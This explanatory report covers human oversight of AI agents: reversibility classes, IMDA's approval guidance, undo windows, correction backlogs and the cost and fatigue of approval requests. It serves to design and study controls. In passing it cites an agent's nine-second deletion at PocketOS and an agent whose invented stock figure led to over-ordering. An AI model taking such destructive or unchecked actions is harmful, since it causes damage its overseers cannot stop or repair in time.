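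IMDA recommends that a person approve irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, outgoing messages and payments. This recommendation applies to single actions, whereas Canada's rule requires a human decision in every case once a system reaches Level III. IMDA also prefers access controls to written instructions. An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it, however it interprets its prompt.

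The framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, set limits for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them without an engineer |
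| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose and propose; an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, software releases | Nothing |

This is a sensible way to combine severity with reversibility, and it keeps engineers out of most routine work. But a yes-or-no label for reversibility can miss lasting harm, as the top row shows. According to IMDA, Dayos can correct errors in tier 1 "without any lasting damage" because every action there is reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of the actions biweekly. If the audits are two weeks apart and the agent gives the wrong employee access to salary records, that employee may have 13 days to read them. An engineer can withdraw the access in seconds, but the employee will still know any salaries they have read. Reversibility Classes put changes of access in R3 and would require approval for each one.

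### Undo windows and slow detection

Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time, called the undo window. An airline may allow refunds for a day after booking, or a bank may recall a transfer until the recipient withdraws the money. Waghmare and Sufi include the undo window as an optional field in their registry but do not use it to define the classes.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives such conditions a larger role. Its software checks an agent's action beforehand by searching for steps that would reverse it, and scores the result from 0 to 1. A reversal that depends on a condition counts only if the condition holds at that moment. The weakest step sets the score for the whole sequence, and the software blocks anything below 0.8. An airline booking could pass this check during its refund period and fail the day after the period ends. The score doesn't show whether anyone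 would notice a mistake before then.

An undo window protects people only if somebody notices the error before the window closes. Suppose the window is 48 hours, like the one on Railway's dashboard, and an unnoticed error is equally likely to be found in any given hour. If people take a day on average to notice an error, they will catch 86 percent of errors in time. If they take a week on average, they will catch only 25 percent, and the rest will become permanent.

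An organisation could therefore treat an action as reversible only if the window for undoing it is longer than the time the organisation takes to find, say, 95 percent of errors. If it finds an error after one day on average, finding 95 percent takes about three days, so a 48-hour window would be too short. The agent could still act alone if the organisation lengthened the window or started checking the agent's work every evening.

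The person who notices a mistake may also be outside the organisation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a customer should be able to challenge an action without access to an employee's control panel, and that challenges need time. If a bank's agent makes a wrong transfer and the customer reads her statement at the end of the month, a 48-hour window for challenging it is useless to her.

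The paper also recommends describing an undo by the effects it reverses. For example, restoring a file on a programmer's computer does not retract the software release that contained it. The organisation should plan the recovery for every type of action before the agent starts work, and ask for more evidence and independent review when less of the possible damage could be repaired.

### Reversible errors that outrun the repairs

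Labels for single actions also don't show when an agent makes small, reversible errors faster than people can correct them. Suppose an online shop's agent updates 2,000 customer addresses a day and gets ten (0.5 percent) wrong. The shop has one employee to correct them, who can fix only eight a day because phoning the customer makes each correction take an hour.

The backlog grows by two a day. After 100 working days, 200 customers have a wrong address, and the next customer affected waits 25 working days for a correction. The agent's actions are all still reversible, and each correction still takes an hour.

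The shop could base the limit on how many errors it can correct. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, eight corrections a day are enough for 1,600 updates a day, and clearing a backlog would require fewer updates than that. Hiring more people would help less if the errors came to light slowly. If each one went unnoticed for 20 days, about 200 wrong addresses would be in use at any time, however many employees were available to correct them.

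A limit based on the average error rate doesn't protect against a sudden failure. If a faulty update made every address wrong for one day, the employee would need 250 working days to phone all 2,000 customers. A program might restore the old addresses in a minute, but it would also erase the corrections customers had made themselves.

A limit on unchecked actions would work better here. The shop can repair at most 80 errors in ten working days. If it wanted no customer to wait longer than that, the agent would have to stop after 80 updates until someone had checked a sample or the shop had tested a faster way to undo them. This limit is strict, so it would probably lead the shop to build the faster undo.

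Existing schemes have only parts of such a limit. R2 allows a budget that a person approves in advance, though the budget is meant to cap the cost of compensation. IMDA suggests limits on how often an agent can use a tool, and warns that an early mistake can spread, for example when an invented stock figure leads an agent to order too many goods. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calculates a reversibility ratio for an entire task, but the ratio depends on the tools and is fixed before the task begins, so it would not change as the shop's backlog grew. The paper also treats the time an agent has spent as a sunk cost that does not affect decisions to roll back.

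### What approvals cost

Asking a person before every risky action leads to many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their gate to records of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks, such as changing a flight or answering a customer. It would have required approval for 1,904 of the agent's actions, or 22 percent. Only 119 of the 770 tasks that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

A simpler rule that asks before any change to data would have produced 1,895 requests, so the five classes did not save people any work in this test. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks, their gate would have paused more harmful actions than the simpler rule, but this advantage depended on treating web pages as a possible route for leaks.

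Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each request for approval. Reviewing every action would take more than eight hours, and reviewing 22 percent of them would take about an hour and 50 minutes. If the agent asked only before irreversible actions, and these made up 0.8 percent of the total as in Anthropic's data, the reviews would take four minutes. The two percentages come from very different kinds of work, but the gap is large enough to show why the threshold for asking matters.

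People also stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose above 40 percent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic thinks this shows that they had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. It argues that governments should not require approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

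Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the argument is convincing for reversible work. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the file. The argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, because people need time to step in. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to read the agent's output and stop it. Recovery time therefore helps decide which kind of oversight is enough. People can watch and interrupt if they can repair any damage done before they react. Otherwise, they need to approve actions in advance.

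Blocking an agent can prevent useful work, because some jobs require an irreversible step. Kang and colleagues tried their software with six models on simulated tasks in three industries. Average scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Scores often rose for weaker models on airline tasks, but the strongest model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and another model's retail score fell by more than half. The scores measure completed tasks and don't account for any harm the software prevented.

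Organisations can check whether human approval still catches an agent's mistakes. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject requests and how long they take to answer, since very few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they approve everything. Few rejections could also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. An organisation could tell the difference by mixing in harmless requests that it knows to be wrong and seeing whether people reject them.

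Making an action reversible is often better than asking for approval. A company can move deleted files to a bin for 30 days or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. Holding an email, like testing a model before publishing its weights, leaves time to act on what is learned, but it only helps if someone or something checks the message during the hold. Saving a copy first can also lower an action's class, provided that the software confirms the copy before the agent acts. In the 1,209 ordinary tasks, saving copies would have removed only one approval request, because few actions met the conditions.
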